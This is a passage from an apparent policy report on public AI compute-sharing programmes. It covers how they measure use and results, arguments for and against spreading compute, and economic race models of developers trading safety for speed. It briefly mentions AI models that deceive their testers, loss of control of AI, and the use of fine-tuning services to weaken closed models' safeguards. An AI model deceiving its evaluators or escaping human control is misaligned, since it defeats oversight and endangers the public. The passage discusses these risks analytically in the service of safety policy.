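Most programmes report how many people they have given compute to. NSF counts more than 800 NAIRR projects. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* counts around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year, and describes ten of the projects. These figures show that people want free compute, as expected. The ten projects described are good examples, but they don't show what the other 990 or so achieved.

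Company schemes often report even less. Seven of the ten schemes in *After the Award* had no measure of use or results. For an eighth, OpenAI's free subscriptions, the published figures cover scientists' use of ChatGPT in general rather than use by the people who won the subscriptions. Only the other two, a University of Toronto scheme and a Connecticut consortium, collected such information about their own users.

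*After the Award* recommends measuring use, which can reveal problems that award counts don't show. In India, for example, about 40% of the GPUs assigned to users were idle. Every programme could publish both the hours it awarded and the hours people used.

Results are much harder to measure. CAIS counts papers and citations, and London Economics asked AIRR's users whether access had led to an innovation. Both are better than counting awards, but neither shows what would have happened without the compute. Writing about research grants, Allen and Taufer also warn that a measure may stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If a programme renewed allocations based mainly on the number of papers, researchers would have a reason to split the same work into more papers.

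Gateway's lottery could provide better evidence if UKRI followed up the losers as well as the winners. It would have to analyse new and returning users separately, because new users get priority. If 30% of losers would release a paper, model or product within two years, and an award raised this to 40%, UKRI would need to follow about 350 winners and 350 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Losers can apply again, so some would get compute later and the comparison would understate the benefit.

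Safety has to be measured separately, because counting projects can't show whether a programme has made any AI safer. The simplest measure to start with is the share of compute that goes to safety research. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated this share at about 6% of its own research compute, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

Public programmes could produce a better estimate than this, because they already have written descriptions of most projects and know how many hours of compute each one received. They could then ask the researchers on safety projects whether they found a flaw in a widely used model and whether the developer fixed it.

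## Whether spreading compute makes AI development safer

People disagree about whether AI would be safer if more or fewer organisations could build it. The answer affects how much compute governments should share, and with whom.

### The argument for spreading

The case for sharing compute as a safety measure goes roughly like this:

1. A few companies have the most capable AI because they have the most compute.
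2. Public programmes can give other people enough compute to change that.
3. If capability were less concentrated, no company would have so much unchecked power.

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "broad participation is how we avoid catastrophic failure". He wants a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute and the best models.

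Compute explains a lot about who is at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, with its training compute, release date and developer. Models trained with ten times as much compute tended to score higher, for example 69% instead of 50%. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while the better methods that all developers shared had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

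Compute matters much less below the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained about a third of the differences in scores. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years. A university with a modest allocation can therefore train a much better model than it could have in 2023, although it can't catch up with the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that when training gets cheaper, more people can afford a model of a given quality, but the richest developers can also afford a better one than before.

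The study by Mertens and colleagues only covers data up to March 2025. It estimates compute from a model's size and the amount of text the model learned from, which leaves out the compute used in experiments to develop the model. Compute alone also isn't enough to build a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that organisations other than the leading developers have most of the world's AI compute, but most of them haven't built a frontier model.

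The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that public programmes can shift enough compute. NAIRR, AIRR, EuroHPC and the IndiaAI Mission have about 93,000 GPUs between them, if EuroHPC has the 40,000 H100-equivalents assumed earlier. Even counting every older chip as a full H100, that is 1.5% of what the five leading developers were using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, so OpenAI alone added an average of about 93,000 every 25 days.

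The planned expansions would do little to change this. If Britain reaches its target for AIRR and the EU builds all seven gigafactories at their minimum full size, these and today's other programmes would together have about 800,000 H100-equivalents. That would be less than 1% of the leading developers' compute by the end of 2029, even if their compute only doubles every year.

A government could instead put nearly all its compute into one project. Tan and colleagues point out that European groups used public machines to train separate models for Finnish, Norwegian, Italian and other languages, and that this left none of them with enough compute for a frontier model. But matching even the smallest of the five developers would take 615,000 H100s, which would cost $24 billion at the price NSF paid to expand Expanse, or 800 times NAIRR's budget for the 2026 fiscal year. The kind of commons Konwinski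 wants would need money on this scale, and it would have to turn most applicants away because a frontier training run would use most of the machine.

It's also unclear how much a rival would reduce unchecked power. Marciniak argues that the danger depends on more than a provider's size, and is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and can't effectively challenge those decisions. A second provider makes the first easier to replace, but two secretive companies may be nearly as hard to hold to account as one. A government that owns the only alternative also gains power over the people who depend on that alternative.

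Researchers who test an AI company's claims make its decisions easier to see, and they need far less compute than a rival developer does. With budgets close to current levels, programmes that share compute can fund these researchers but can't fund competitors to the frontier developers.

### The argument against spreading

The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. Public compute lets more organisations build or alter dangerous AI.
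2. Each of those organisations is another chance of misuse or a serious accident.
3. Governments can regulate a few developers more easily than many.

The risk from adding AI developers depends much more on how dangerous the new ones are than on how many there are. Suppose each of five frontier developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 4.9%. With 20 such developers, it would be 18%. But if the 15 newcomers are university groups that each carry a hundredth of the risk, the total rises only to 5.0%.

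The effect of spreading compute on safety depends partly on the kind of capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes dangers that appear once a model reaches a certain level of ability from contests in which the better model wins. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if other models are far better. As training gets cheaper, small developers will eventually reach that level, so restricting compute only delays them. In a contest between companies or armies, whoever keeps buying the most compute can stay ahead indefinitely.

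People also disagree about what happens once many developers have very capable models. Each additional developer adds to the danger if a single badly aligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but spreading capability may help if many well-behaved systems can protect people from a few bad ones. That protection seems more plausible against cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws, than against a new disease, which could spread long before anyone has a vaccine.

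A criminal doesn't need to train a model, because altering an open-weight one takes very little compute. Anyone who can rent a GPU can do it without naming their colleagues or writing a proposal, so withholding public compute prevents very little of this kind of misuse. Gomes adds that researchers have also weakened the safeguards of closed models using the fine-tuning services that companies sell, and restricting open weights wouldn't stop that.

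The reply is weaker for large awards. Someone with a million GPU-hours could train a specialised model, perhaps in biology, of a kind that nobody has released. They could also run many copies of an altered model. If one copy needs eight GPUs, a million GPU-hours would keep 100 copies running for seven weeks. It makes sense to look more closely at the purpose of these projects, even if small awards need only a quick check.

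Programmes that help people release new open models carry another risk. Tan and colleagues, who support public AI, acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Developers have to find flaws by attacking their own models, then watch for harm after release, and small teams often can't afford to do this. A programme could reduce this risk by funding safety testing along with the training run.

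Fewer developers are probably easier to regulate, but having only a few doesn't guarantee strong regulation. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Gan (2026) describes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Getting 60 companies to sign would have been much harder, but the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

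Small compute awards don't add to the number of frontier developers that governments have to regulate, so the concern about that number growing applies more to gigafactories and national model builders.

### Where people go if they can't get access

Gomes argues that restriction can also push people towards providers that nobody monitors. He expects more activity to stay auditable if governments also offer subsidised, monitored cloud computing. He prefers that open weights remain available, with security features in the chips that let inspectors check how people use them.

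Some evidence suggests that people get around restrictions on AI. Free software already lets people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see them. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools they had banned. But an employee who uses a banned chatbot because it's convenient is very different from a researcher who has been refused GPUs. The survey also doesn't show whether an approved alternative would have kept those employees away from the banned tools.

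When users leave a compute programme and get their compute elsewhere, the danger depends on who they are. A student who studies a small model on a laptop instead does little harm, and a determined criminal would avoid a monitored service anyway. It matters most to keep careless developers, who might release a capable model without testing it. A programme could require them to test it first, whereas a foreign GPU rental company probably wouldn't.

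The argument that public compute improves safety by drawing users away from private clusters also depends on real monitoring. The host of a GPU cluster usually can't tell what a job is for, so moving users from a private cluster to a public one may not reveal much. The argument is therefore stronger for public services that run models for their users, where the host can see every prompt, than for grants of GPU-hours.

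### A model of developers who race

The arguments so far treat each developer's behaviour as fixed, but a developer might respond to a rival getting cheaper compute by cutting its own spending on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this problem mathematically.

Each developer in the model buys compute and splits it in two. Xp is the compute it uses to improve performance, and Xs is the compute it uses for safety. They produce performance p and safety s:

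p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how well the developer turns compute into safety and performance, and α and β measure how quickly each grows with more compute. If α and β are both 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance, or to double its safety at a given level of performance. θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer puts more compute into safety. If θ is negative, better-performing systems are easier to make safe.

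The safety figure s is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so the probability that it doesn't is s/(1 + s). Odds of 9, for example, mean a 90% chance of safety. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so the joint safety σ, the chance that none of them does, is the product of their individual probabilities.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. With compute at price r, a developer's expected payoff is

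σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp).

Each developer chooses how much compute to use for safety (Xs) and performance (Xp) to maximise its own payoff, given what its rivals are doing. Using compute for performance raises a developer's chance of winning and lowers its rivals', while using it for safety protects the rivals too. Developers therefore have a reason to use less compute for safety than would be best for them as a group.

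### When cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely

Replacing p in the safety equation with B × Xp^β gives

s = (A/B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ).

Now suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer buys c times as much for both purposes. Its safety odds change by a factor of

c^α × c^(−θβ) = c^(α − θβ).

If α > θβ, or equivalently θ < α/β, the exponent is positive and the extra compute makes the developer safer. If θ > α/β, the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A higher compute price has the opposite effect because developers buy less compute, so it raises safety only if θ > α/β.

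For example, if two identical developers have α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is 1. Both start with safety odds of 9, then double their compute and keep the same split.

| | Before | After, if θ = 1.5 | After, if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in safety odds | – | × 0.84 | × 1.19 |
| Each developer's odds | 9 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Chance that a given developer causes no disaster | 90% | 88% | 91% |
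| Chance that neither does | 81% | 78% | 84% |

With ten times the compute, the chance of avoiding a disaster would fall to 70% or rise to 89%. In the full model, developers also change how they divide their compute. If safety gets worse, they move some compute to safety, which makes the fall smaller but doesn't reverse it.

Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues point to research on language models in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as the models grew, which might suggest a low θ. But that research measured how chatbots answer people, so it's weak evidence about systems that could cause a disaster. A company might also find that θ is low for ordinary mistakes, because customers won't buy an unreliable product, but much higher for a model that can deceive its testers.

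### Subsidising one developer

The effects differ when only one developer gets cheaper compute. A sufficiently large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because the developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, and it can then afford to spend heavily on safety. With a smaller subsidy, the rivals can still compete, and safety may get worse before it gets better.

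This result depends on developers caring only about winning a fixed prize and avoiding disaster. If the winner also wants the most powerful system possible, it may keep spending on performance after its rivals have fallen behind. The result also supports concentrating compute rather than spreading it. Belfield makes a similar argument for his allied project, which could be so far ahead that it wouldn't need to cut corners.

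In the model, giving a modest subsidy to the more careful developer is often not the safest choice. The less careful rival falls behind and cuts its safety spending to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Subsidising the less careful developer can even be better, because it relieves some of the pressure to race, and the careful developer won't reduce safety as much in response.

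Helping the careful developer is reliably better only under narrower conditions. Its rival must greatly underestimate how hard safety is, and the winner of the race must be the only developer able to cause a disaster.

Helping a weaker developer catch up can also be harmful. When better performance makes safety much harder, two evenly matched developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. Subsidising the stronger developer is then less harmful than giving the same subsidy to the weaker one, though giving no subsidy may be better still. When safety and performance improve together, helping the weaker developer can be the better choice.

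Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model by computer for many combinations of values. They didn't prove the results mathematically, so there could be exceptions among the values they didn't try.

### Why the model fits access programmes poorly

Developers in the model can't enter the race or leave it completely. The model therefore can't show what happens when a programme creates a new developer, which is what opponents of spreading compute worry about most.

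Every user of compute in the model is also trying to win, but most people who get an allocation want to write a paper, design a drug or test someone else's model. The formula gives them unrealistic chances of winning. Suppose a group has 50,000 GPU-hours, about a seven-thousandth of the frontier run assumed earlier. If β is 0.5 and the group is otherwise like a frontier developer, its performance would be about an eighty-fourth of the developer's. It would then have a 1 in 85 chance of beating that developer, although no real group could do this with 50,000 GPU-hours.

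The model also leaves out outside scrutiny, which is one of the main reasons for giving researchers compute. In the model, a developer becomes safer only by spending its own compute, so a university that finds and reports a flaw in a company's AI system has no effect. In the example with θ = 1.5, outsiders could cancel the harm from doubling compute if their work made each developer's safety spending 19% more productive. It's hard to say whether they could achieve that much.

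The model is more useful for large subsidies to companies that want to reach the frontier than for NAIRR and the CAIS cluster, which hardly affect what frontier developers pay for compute or how close their race is. A government that subsidises a slightly more careful national champion, for instance, should ask how rivals will respond.

### What later models change

In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether more compute helps safety depends on the technology parameters θ, α and β. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), it depends instead on the number of companies. The companies in this model divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work.

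As more companies join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe and would give up its chance of winning. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that same threshold. UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because they then have room to devote resources to both safety and speed.

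This would favour limiting the number of frontier developers and supporting the ones that remain, which is nearly the opposite of spreading compute. But in the model, a government project that used public compute and put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more cautious. The project would probably have to be a serious competitor to have this effect, and current public programmes are far too small for that.

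Gan also finds that more labs make the race faster. In his model, a lab will accept another month's delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. The first part is the loss from waiting, r, multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second part comes from the prize. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, Gan's values give 8.3% a month. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

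| | Compute spent on capability research | Time to AI that beats top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The times run from when AI can automate machine learning engineering. The probabilities aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, and it supports concerns about adding frontier developers. But each lab in the model has its own frontier-scale compute, so the table doesn't apply to a startup with a million GPU-hours.

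Spreading knowledge has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The catastrophe in Gan's model is loss of control of AI, so the model leaves out the extra misuse that publication might cause. NAIRR's rule that results must be open does little to slow the race, because it doesn't apply to the frontier developers' own research.

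Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition doesn't always speed companies up, because a company may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. They also find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. This is a reason for compute programmes to support unusual approaches, although that support would matter only if the approaches eventually reached the market.

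*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence from real people. Players who were losing a short race game tended to take more risks. This complicates the advice not to help weaker developers, since falling behind may itself make them careless. But the researchers found the pattern while exploring their data rather than in a planned test. Players also risked only their own results, whereas an AI disaster would hurt other people.

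Secrecy may make all of this worse. Gan describes another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies find it harder to slow down together when they can hide what their AI can do. Independent testers could help by showing each company what its rivals have built, but only if the companies gave them access to unreleased models.
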